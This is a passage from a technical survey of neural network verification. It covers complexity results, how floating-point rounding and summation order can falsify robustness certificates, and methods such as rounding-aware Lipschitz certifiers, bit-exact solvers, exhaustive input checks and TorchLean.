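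Many graph networks also have a global readout, which adds a sum over the entire graph to the information each node receives. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer et al., 2025) shows that, for quantized networks with a readout, deciding whether there is a graph that fits a description and that the network accepts is NEXPTIME-complete. Proving that every graph of a certain kind has a property is complete for coNEXPTIME, the class of NEXPTIME problems with their "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

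With a readout, the algorithm can't discard a finished branch, because every node's value depends on a total that includes that branch. Chernobrovkin and colleagues instead group nodes into types that agree on every intermediate result and count the nodes of each type. There can be exponentially many types. Their proof assumes arithmetic in which a result that overflows stays at the maximum value. At one point it also replaces repeated addition with multiplication, which they note is valid for some fixed-point formats but not for floating-point numbers.

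A readout makes a network much harder to verify but has little effect on the compute needed to run it. If the number of nodes is limited, finding a counterexample is NP-complete again.

### The results in one table

The last column gives the complexity of finding an input that produces the required output. "Bit width in binary" means that the number of bits is given separately, in binary, as part of the problem.

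| Network | What is bounded | Decidable? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder, idealised | Nothing | No | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder, idealised | Precision, to a multiple of log n | No | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Input length, in unary | Yes | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Input length, in binary | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder, repeating position codes | Precision | Yes | In NEXPTIME |
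| Transformer encoder, any position codes | Precision | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard |
| Feedforward, exact arithmetic, linear conditions | Number of inputs | Yes | NP-complete |
| Feedforward, quantised, linear or bit-vector conditions | Number of inputs, precision | Yes | NP-complete |
| Feedforward, bit width in binary, linear conditions | Number of inputs, precision | Yes | NP-complete |
| Feedforward, bit width in binary, bit-vector conditions, fixed-point or constant exponent width | Number of inputs, precision | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
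| Feedforward, bit width in binary, bit-vector conditions, general floating-point | Number of inputs, precision | Yes | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Graph network without readout | Precision | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Graph network without readout | Precision, layers, neighbours per node (in unary) | Yes | In NP |
| Graph network with readout | Precision | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Graph network with readout | Precision, number of nodes | Yes | NP-complete |

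### Two sizes

A verifier can try every input to a very small network, as Melo and colleagues suggest for systems with L-bit inputs. Five 8-bit inputs have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Checking them all takes about 13 days at a million checks a second. A sixth input multiplies the time by 256, to almost nine years.

Language models have far too many possible inputs to check one by one. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024, so it has 50,257¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴, full-length inputs. Shorter inputs add about 0.002% to the total. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

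### Worst cases and particular networks

A verifier doesn't have to try every input, which would be hopeless with numbers this large. The two linear programs for the maximum network covered infinitely many inputs. As with checkers, a problem that is hard in general can have manageable cases. The hardness proofs deliberately construct difficult networks that encode tilings or logical formulas. Training is not designed to produce such networks, and a trained network may be much easier to verify.

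Solvers can take vastly different amounts of time on the same task. Henzinger and colleagues tested solvers on a 6-bit network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The task was to prove that small changes to an image don't change its label, or find a change that does. If each pixel may move up or down by one level, an image has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴. Two existing setups took a median of 2,798 and 8,803 seconds per image, and the team's own solver took 5 seconds. These figures exclude images on which a solver timed out, which probably understates the difference because the older setups timed out much more often.

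Whether a check can be settled depends as much on the property being checked as on the solver, even when the complexity class is the same. With changes of one level per pixel, the new solver settled all 99 images it checked, but with changes of up to four levels it settled only 56%. On a second set of images, which show clothing instead of digits, it settled 87% and 41%.

For the same reason, two problems in the same class can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. Alsmann and colleagues conclude from their NP results that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with existing solvers for real-valued ones. NP-completeness doesn't imply this. It guarantees only that each problem can be translated into the other in polynomial time, but the translation may still be large, and a solver may handle it badly. Henzinger and colleagues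 give a reason to expect difficulty. Solvers for real-valued networks exploit the two straight pieces of ReLU, but rounding turns ReLU into a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits.

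## Does a proof about a network over the real numbers hold for the network that runs?

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which avoids the small jumps that rounding adds to its output. A proof about that function doesn't necessarily hold for the network that runs, because the computer rounds after nearly every operation. Researchers have found that rounding breaks these guarantees in ordinary trained networks only in borderline cases. But they have also built networks that pass verification and then misclassify almost every image in some deployment environments.

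### Number format and order of operations

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the default rule rounds it to 2²⁴. A program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gets 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit format keeps 53 digits, so it can store 2²⁴ + 1 and gives the correct answer, 1.

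The 64-bit format likewise cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³, so reordering 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ to subtract first changes the result from 0 to 1.

A unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of numbers, and these can be added in very many orders. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order as a series of steps, each of which replaces two of the remaining numbers with their rounded sum. There are 3 such orders for three numbers, 18 for four, and about 2.6 billion for ten. Many of these compute the same partial sums and so always give the same result, but even without the duplicates there are over 34 million ways to add ten numbers.

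Networks usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traces the order of additions to three causes:

- The chip's circuits fix the order within small blocks of numbers, and different generations of chip use different blocks.
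- Software decides how to combine the blocks. Its choice depends on the version of the software, the number format and the shape of the data, including how many inputs the GPU processes together (the batch size).
- Some programs let each part add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Which part finishes first depends on memory delays and even on the chip's temperature, so the order can change from one run to the next.

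Only the last of these makes a computation unpredictable on a fixed setup. Cankaya found it in a few routines for low-bit language models, but otherwise got bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip, software, settings and batch size stayed the same.

Graph neural networks are more exposed, because a standard library for them uses shared totals to combine the numbers from neighbouring nodes. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, show that changing only the order of addition can change a classification. They first tested a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 products and checks whether the total is at least 0, on an input whose exact total is 0. Over 1,000 identical runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the computed total varied by up to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction, so the label changed too. When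 they rearranged the sum themselves, the variation was about three times as large.

The effect occurs only for inputs very close to the boundary between two labels. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues moved the input 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ away from the boundary, none of their rearrangements changed the label. Nearer the boundary, they could push the classifier towards a chosen label at least 82.7% of the time by choosing what other work ran on the same GPU. They conclude that standard robustness results may be up to 4.6% too high because such machine-level details are left out.

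### The verification problem, written twice

A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so to check whether it is robust around an image x\*, we can subtract every other label's score from the score of the label it gives x\*. The differences are called margins, and the label stays the same as long as no margin is negative. Let f(x) be the list of margins for an image x, computed with exact real numbers. The usual verification problem is to prove:

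for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε: f(x) ≥ 0

Here ‖x − x\*‖ is the distance between the two images, for instance the largest change to any one pixel.

Szász and colleagues write a second version for the deployed network. For a deployment environment E, let r(x; E) be the set of all outputs that the network has some chance of producing for x. The problem is now to prove:

for every representable x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε, and every z in r(x; E): z ≥ 0

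If the environment always adds in the same order, r(x; E) contains a single output. If the order varies, r(x; E) may contain many outputs, and all of them have to pass, including one that appears once in a million runs.

Neither statement implies the other. Suppose the smallest margin of f near x\* is 10⁻⁹, but rounding can shift a margin by 10⁻⁶. Then f is robust, but the machine may compute a negative margin and change the label. Conversely, f may have a negative margin only at images whose pixel values the machine can't represent. The machine never receives those images, so the deployed network may be robust even though f isn't. Theoretical soundness concerns the statement about f, and practical soundness concerns the statement about r.

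### What interval bounds guarantee

Szász and colleagues prove their results for a simple function, the sum of a few fixed numbers. Networks compute many sums, so a method that fails on this function can also fail on networks. They first examine the method that tracks a range for each quantity. To allow for its own rounding errors, the verifier rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up.

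Their first proposition is that the verifier's final range contains the exact sum whatever order the verifier uses, and also contains the machine's result if the machine adds in the same order. Suppose that, in one addition, the machine's two numbers lie within the verifier's two ranges. Their exact sum is then at least the sum of the two lower ends. Rounding never puts a larger number below a smaller one, so the machine's rounded sum is at least the sum of the lower ends rounded down. The same argument works for the upper ends, and repeating it for every addition covers the whole sum. Interval bounds therefore hold in an environment with a known, fixed order, provided the verifier uses that order.

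If the verifier and the machine add the same numbers in different orders, the guarantee can fail. For example, a verifier that adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with the two 1s, gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Both steps are exact, so the range it computes contains only that number. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216. The verifier would confirm that the sum is at least 16,777,217, which is true of the real numbers but false of the machine's result. A more precise verifier would make the same mistake, because this one made no rounding errors.

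If the order of addition varies in an environment, the order with the smallest result would give a lower bound and the order with the largest result an upper one, but simple rules don't find those orders. For example, adding from the largest number to the smallest doesn't always give the smallest result, even though small numbers tend to be rounded away. Take 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25. If we start with 2²⁴, each 1.25 is rounded up to 2, and the result is 2²⁴ + 6. If we add the small numbers first, we get 3.75, and adding that to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ + 4 after rounding. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general, as is the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error.

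Modern verifiers mostly use sharper methods, which keep track of formulas and so can work out x − x as 0. A sum of fixed numbers has nothing to cancel, so these methods reduce to ranges and have the same weakness. Some verifiers also widen each range to allow for rounding in the deployed network, but not always by enough. If the machine adds nine 1s to 2²⁴ one at a time, each addition rounds back to 2²⁴. A verifier that adds the 1s first widens its range by only a few units, so the range doesn't reach down to 2²⁴.

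These failures show that some sums defeat the method in any environment that allows every order of summation, but not that any particular trained network does. A verifier can avoid them by following the order the deployment uses. It often can't determine that order from the file it receives, because, as Manino and colleagues point out, exchange formats for networks such as ONNX don't contain enough details of the implementation.

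### Ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers to see whether existing tools fail in practice. They used ten configurations, which differed in number format and in whether the verifier ran on a CPU or a GPU. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The complete verifiers found this network robust on 97 of the first 100 test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

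They then made altered versions, built to behave differently in different environments. Each version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version's accuracy was 0.11% when a GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11% when the same GPU and software processed ten at a time.

In an environment where a network gets nearly everything wrong, it isn't robust on any of the 100 images it should classify correctly. Szász and colleagues therefore counted a configuration as sound on a version only if it reported 0% robust accuracy.

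| What the network's behaviour depends on | Environments with 0.11% accuracy | Configurations that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | One of the two formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, middle case | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In the number-format test, the verifier configurations wrongly certified between 94 and 97 of the 100 images. Each configuration computed in one format while the network failed in the other, so the test checked whether a verifier's guarantees hold in formats other than its own. The result doesn't rule out a reliable verifier designed for the format in use, and Szász and colleagues recommend building verifiers that way.

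In the hardest ordering case, the network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still have caught it, because it is very hard to list all the orders that a complex environment might use. That is reasonable if the environment is unknown, but if an operator knows that the harmful orders never occur, a certificate for this network would be correct. In the middle case, four configurations did detect the problem. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the underlying methods don't guarantee detection.

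Szász and colleagues also concede that anyone who inspected these networks would easily notice the alterations. They wanted to show that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, and a conspicuous example is enough for that. The experiment doesn't measure how often rounding invalidates the guarantees of ordinary networks.

### Borderline images

Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found false certificates for networks that nobody had tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they trained two image classifiers to be robust, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They checked both with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be sound and complete, which Szász and colleagues later tested.

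They looked for images around which the network was only just robust. If a network is robust around a bright image but not around a very dark one, its smallest margin passes through zero at some brightness in between. Images just on the robust side of that point can have a smallest margin arbitrarily close to zero. A complete verifier has to certify these images, but a tiny rounding error is enough to make the certificate false.

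Jia and Rinard used 32 images from each collection and five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image within the allowed distance that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had certified that none existed. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 cases, while a method that uses matrix multiplication on a GPU accounted for only 8.

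Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, a conservative, incomplete verifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about these borderline cases. They could mislead CROWN only by choosing the network's architecture and weights themselves. This suggested that a conservative verifier might be safe on ordinary networks, because its bounds would leave room for rounding errors.

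### Does caution absorb the rounding?

Murray (2026) tested this idea in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a margin can change. If the image moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d. The certifier therefore accepts an image as robust to changes of up to ε if each of its margins is greater than L × ε. For example, with a margin of 5, L = 10 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 3, so the label can't change.

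This check leaves room for rounding errors in two ways. The image passed with a slack of 5 − 3 = 2. L is also a worst case over all images, so the check may overestimate how far the margin can fall near this one. If the margin actually falls by at most 1 here, rather than 3, that leaves room for another 2. Rounding can then make the certificate false only if the errors in the margins at the original and changed images add up to at least 4.

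No choice of L can remove the problem entirely, because rounding can make a network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close together the inputs are. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, x + 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ when x is 1, but 2²⁴ + 2 when x is the next representable number, about 1.0000001.

Murray attacked a certifier by James Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself. The networks were Tobler's team's own classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing.

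Murray first searched for false certificates by moving from test images towards the boundary between two labels, stopping after 30 false certificates for each network. The certified image could be any image that the number format can represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates had radii ε of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. These are far too small to matter for ordinary 8-bit images, where changing one pixel by a single level moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004, which is roughly 2,000 times the largest of these radii. In 64-bit arithmetic, the radii were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. But in 16-bit arithmetic, they ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, so the largest were bigger than a one-level change.

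The second search was closer to how people use certificates. For every test image that the certifier accepted at the network's standard radius, Murray looked for another 8-bit image within that radius that the 32-bit network classified differently, and found none for any of the three networks. Such a search can miss counterexamples, so the result doesn't prove that none exist, but it fits the explanation that most test images have slack much larger than the rounding errors.

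For the third search, Murray assumed that an adversary had set the weights. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But the rounding errors in the network's output were about a million times larger, and the same kind of search now refuted some of the certificates.

| Dataset | Standard radius | Certificates refuted, ordinary weights | Certificates refuted, adversary's weights |
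|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certified images, and the true numbers may be higher because the search isn't exhaustive. The certifier couldn't distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it analyzes them over the real numbers, where the alteration makes almost no difference.

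### When the gap matters

The gap between f and r hardly matters for an ordinary network in 32-bit arithmetic if its weights come from a trusted source and the test images pass by a wide margin. The smallest standard radius in Murray's study, 0.141, is about 70,000 times the largest radius at which ordinary weights produced a false certificate. A real-number verifier is therefore reliable enough to estimate the share of test images that such a network handles robustly. That estimate is still not a guarantee about the deployed network, because the verifier never checked how large the rounding errors are.

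With 16-bit arithmetic, the safety factor shrinks to about 16. These networks are small, with at most about a dozen layers, so the same factor may not hold for much larger ones.

Thin margins matter most when an attacker chooses the inputs. A test set contains few borderline images, but an attacker can search for them, as Jia and Rinard did. Suppose a system certifies each image as it arrives and acts automatically on the certified ones. Wide margins on ordinary images don't protect it, because the attacker will submit an image with almost no margin. A complete verifier is especially exposed because it has to certify every image that is robust over the real numbers, however narrowly.

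A real-number certificate gives no protection if the weights come from an untrusted source. A company might download a network, verify it and deploy it because it passed. Experiments by Szász and colleagues show that such a network can then fail on almost every image, and Murray's show that it can also keep its normal accuracy while some of its certificates are false. Testing the network in its deployment environment would quickly reveal an accuracy of 0.11%, but probably not 24 false certificates among 9,549.

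A safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999, works only if someone has proved a limit on the rounding errors of the particular network. Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because nothing guarantees that the margin covers the rounding errors, especially if an adversary can choose weights that enlarge them. Murray's own certifier calculates the required limit.

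## How can the system that actually runs be verified?

To prove something about the deployed network, researchers have to account for rounding. Some calculate how far rounding can move the outputs and accept only margins wide enough to absorb that. Others include the machine's arithmetic in the verification problem, or run the network on every possible input if there are few enough. These methods make different assumptions about the deployment environment, and some can handle much larger networks than others.

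### Allowing for rounding in the margin

Murray attacked a certifier that accepts an image if each margin is greater than L × ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the radius. Murray's own certifier also subtracts two limits on the rounding error. It accepts an image x if, for every other label,

m − L × ε − A − B > 0

Here m is the margin the running network computes for x. A is a proved limit on the rounding error in that margin, and B is a proved limit on the rounding error for any image within distance ε of x.

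The certifier needs both because L applies only to exact margins. The proof gets from x to another image x′ in three steps:

1. The exact margin at x is at least m − A.
2. The exact margin at x′ is lower than that at x by at most L × ε.
3. The margin that the network computes for x′ is lower than the exact one by at most B.

If what remains is positive, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

In the earlier example, the margin is 5, L = 10 and ε = 0.3. If A and B are both 0.0001, then 5 − 3 − 0.0002 = 1.9998, so the image passes. An image with a margin of 3.0001 would pass the old check but not the new one. Rounding errors were about a million times larger in the networks whose weights Murray altered. If A and B are both 100 to reflect this, neither image passes. The new certifier accepted nothing on those networks at the standard radii, and it rejected every false certificate that Murray's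 searches had found.

The certifier calculates A and B layer by layer. If rounding can have changed one layer's outputs by at most D, the limit for the next layer is α × D + β, where α is the most that the next layer can magnify an existing error and β is the most new error it can add. With an exact input, and α = 2 and β = 0.001 in every layer, the limits for the first three layers are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.007. The certifier also checks that no number can overflow, because the error formulas don't apply if one does.

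The error limit for a sum holds in whatever order the machine adds the numbers. The guarantee therefore covers the reordering that defeated the verifiers Szász and colleagues tested, although the machine-checked version of Murray's proof covers only one order. But a limit that holds for every order has to be large. For 784 products, one per pixel of an MNIST image, it is about 0.005% of the products' combined size in 32-bit arithmetic and about 47% in 16-bit arithmetic, where the certifier accepts no images.

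### What the allowance costs

Murray tested the certifier on six networks in 32-bit arithmetic and compared it with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. EMNIST contains handwritten characters. ERAN's software can't read HIGGS, which contains measurements from particle physics.

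| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
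| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | – | – |

When Murray's certifier allows for rounding, it loses less than four percentage points on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it loses 19. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, which makes the rounding allowance larger, and the radius ε is smaller, which makes L × ε smaller. On average, the rounding allowance is slightly larger than L × ε for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of L × ε for the 62-class EMNIST network. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 one and loses less than one point.

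Before deployment, an engineer can recover part of the loss from rounding by also running the network on an image in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors in that run are tiny, so the difference between the two results is almost exactly the error from 32-bit rounding for that image. The engineer can't repeat this for every image within the radius, but the 64-bit run also shows how large the numbers in each layer are, which gives a smaller B. On CIFAR-10, these measurements recover more than half of the loss.

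ERAN loses more because it adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. Its normal 32-bit mode certifies almost nothing on four of the five image datasets, so Murray used a modified version that undercounts the rounding. ERAN also had to cover a smaller set of changed images. But all six networks were specially trained to have low sensitivity, which suits Murray's method, and ordinary networks may be much harder to certify with it.

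Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per example on a laptop processor, after a one-time calculation for each network that takes up to about three minutes. ERAN takes 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a GPU. The HIGGS network has five hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 4.2 million weights, so the method isn't limited to very small networks.

The guarantee assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately to the nearest representable number, so it does not cover chips that combine several operations before rounding, as many AI accelerators do. Murray also avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because it replaces extremely small numbers with 0. An extension of the theory covers that behaviour, but the machine-checked proof does not include it. The certifier is an unverified Python program that Murray wrote with the help of AI tools.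 Murray validated it partly by reproducing the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier.

### The network as a C program

Engineers can also translate a network into C code and use a software verifier, a tool for finding bugs in ordinary programs. Such tools follow 32-bit arithmetic, so they can find faults that don't exist in real-number arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each unit's output. It computes x / (1 + |x|), which always increases with x in real-number arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger 15.00000286. A verifier should report this pair as a counterexample to the claim that the function never decreases.

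Manino and colleagues collected 912 tasks of this kind, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and determined the right answers in advance wherever possible. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer on the rest.

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. The wrong answers were all false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't make an unsafe network look safe. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran its 2024 competition version without changes.

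Most of the successes were on small pieces of networks. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks about a single layer with 2 to 10 inputs, but less than 10% in every group of complete networks. In one of these groups, where the networks had two hidden layers of 4 to 24 units, ESBMC proved safety only for networks with four units per layer. On wider networks, it solved only tasks that had a counterexample.

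A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. Around 2022 and 2023, ESBMC wrongly declared many of these programs safe because of a bug in its k-induction code, which nobody noticed until the first version of the benchmark came out. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114.

Unlike an ONNX file, C code specifies the number format and the order of operations. A proof about the code covers only deployments that run it, compiled in a way that preserves its meaning. Manino and colleagues generated their code with tools for microcontrollers, and a GPU would run different code. The verifier also needs definitions of functions such as the exponential, since their results can vary between maths libraries. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one library to the tasks that use such functions, almost all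 of CBMC's wrong answers on those tasks disappeared.

FMIPVerify turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For instance, a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU unit is active. The tool allows for rounding by using intervals of real numbers rather than reproducing the arithmetic bit by bit. According to Murray, its tests used images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in Murray's study.

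### Bit-exact solvers for quantised networks

Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. Adding integers is exact as long as nothing overflows, so every order gives the same sum. In the quantised networks that Henzinger and colleagues verified in 2020, each unit adds up its products in a wide integer format and rounds only the total. A solver can then represent the whole calculation bit by bit without knowing how the chip orders the additions.

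Their 6-bit digit classifier had 52,650 parameters, and their solver settled 81% of the robustness questions about it within the time limit. Much of this was due to a quick interval analysis beforehand. If the analysis shows that a unit's input can never be positive, the unit's output is always 0, and the solver can skip the case where the input is positive. Without such simplifications, the solver settled only 22.5% of the questions.

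Henzinger and colleagues also tried reusing multiplications. A program that has already computed 3x, for example, can get 6x by shifting the bits one place. The solver settled almost the same number of questions, perhaps because the reuse interfered with its own shortcuts.

### JET and the verifier's own rounding

A verifier's rounding errors can invalidate its proofs even if the network is an exact mathematical function. Interval methods avoid this by rounding outwards, but PyTorch doesn't let programs control the rounding direction on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot note in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026) that the verifier PyRAT therefore rounds safely on CPUs but not on GPUs. They built JET, a GPU solver that controls the rounding itself.

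JET assigns an interval to every number in the network and looks for an input that breaks the property. It narrows the intervals by working forwards from the allowed inputs and backwards from the forbidden outputs. If this doesn't give an answer, JET splits an interval and examines both halves. The network is safe if JET can rule out a counterexample in every part. If a part shrinks to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a decision, JET stops searching there and can't guarantee safety.

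In preliminary tests on networks that encode logical formulas, Tsao and Talbot report that JET gave sound answers and several established verifiers gave unsound ones. But JET treats the network as a function on real numbers, so its proofs may not hold for the network that runs. Working backwards from a result to its inputs is especially risky. Suppose x = y + z, and both x and z are 2²⁴. JET infers that y must be 0. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, y = 1 also gives x = 2²⁴, because rounding removes the 1. JET could therefore discard an input on which the running network fails.

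### Running every input

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard proposed a much simpler method in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). They applied it to the neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLU units, far too many to check every combination of active and inactive units. But each network has only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed.

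Jia and Rinard add a step that rounds each input to a fixed grid before the network receives it. If each of the five inputs has 20 grid values, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. At a million runs a second, checking them all takes about three seconds per network. The network can no longer respond to differences smaller than a grid step. This is acceptable for ACAS Xu, because the networks replace a lookup table that already used a grid.

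If engineers run this check on the same hardware and software that the aircraft uses, the results include every effect of rounding, compilation and the order of additions, so engineers don't have to describe those effects. But they have to know that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of routines whose order of additions changes between runs. The batch size must also match, because it can affect that order.

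Sometimes engineers can test every possible input instead of using a grid. Manino and colleagues trained single-input networks to approximate a curve, then tried every 32-bit floating-point number from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion of them. This gave them the right answers to 96 verification tasks, of which the software verifiers CBMC and ESBMC solved only 45 and 6, respectively. The size of the network hardly limits this method, but each additional 32-bit input multiplies the number of cases by up to about four billion.

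### Shortening the check by understanding the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten such checks by working out how a network reaches its answers. They trained small transformers to return the largest of several numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them to find its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

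Inspecting the weights showed roughly how the transformers work. They attend more to larger numbers and copy the number with the most attention into the answer. One proof strategy uses this to focus on inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network answers correctly on certain inputs of this kind, it must also answer correctly on inputs that mix them. The computation needed then grows with the cube of the number range, even for longer lists.

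Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler descriptions, such as "attention increases with size". The real weights don't fit such a description exactly, so the proof must assume that the differences combine in the worst possible way. Nobody has explained many of these differences, and together they make the guaranteed accuracy much lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but that a more accurate understanding of the network strengthened them.

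Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to another task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs. Their proof took about a third as long as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for fewer than half of the networks they trained.

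These guarantees concern the average over all inputs, so a network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% may still fail on any particular input. They also don't account for rounding as running the deployed network does, because the shortcuts rearrange its calculations, for example by multiplying two weight matrices together in advance, which can change the rounded result. To cover the running network, such a proof would also need a limit on the rounding error, like Murray's.

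### One definition for execution and proof

A verifier can also prove a property of the wrong network. Engineers usually train a network in PyTorch and export it to a file, which the verifier reads. If the conversion changes how the network pads images, or adds a vector along the wrong dimension of a matrix, the proof may be correct for the exported network but not apply to the deployed one.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to remove this gap in *TORCHLEAN*. TorchLean lets an engineer define a network once in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and then run that definition, train it and prove things about it. Lean can interpret the same definition with exact real numbers, intervals or 32-bit numbers. George and colleagues define the basic 32-bit operations bit by bit and prove that they match the rule "calculate exactly, then round" as long as no result overflows or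 is an error value.

Outside solvers can suggest a proof, but George and colleagues count a result as verified only after Lean has checked the details. On 30 robustness tasks for MNIST networks, TorchLean's own methods verified 6. An outside solver found 13, which would still need that check. TorchLean also certified 318 of 360 images for a much simpler digit classifier with no hidden layers and about 650 parameters.

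Lean's bit-by-bit arithmetic is very slow. When George and colleagues used it to refine a neural controller in one experiment, that stage took about 1,212 seconds, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in Python.

TorchLean still relies on several things that nobody has proved:

- **The chip.** Lean's definition of 32-bit arithmetic is precise, but the hardware has to follow it.
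- **GPU code.** For speed, TorchLean can call Nvidia's libraries and other GPU programs. Engineers can test whether these agree with the Lean definitions, but the order of additions may differ.
- **Lean's fast numbers.** Lean also has built-in floating-point numbers that run directly on the processor, and its proof checker can't examine how they work. The check of the 30 MNIST tasks used these numbers, so its 6 successes depend on them.
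- **Imported files.** The MNIST networks came from ONNX files, which a Python script converted for Lean. A mistake in that script could recreate the gap that TorchLean is meant to close.

### The methods compared

| Method | Part of the finite system it covers | What it takes for granted | Largest system reported |
|---|---|---|---|
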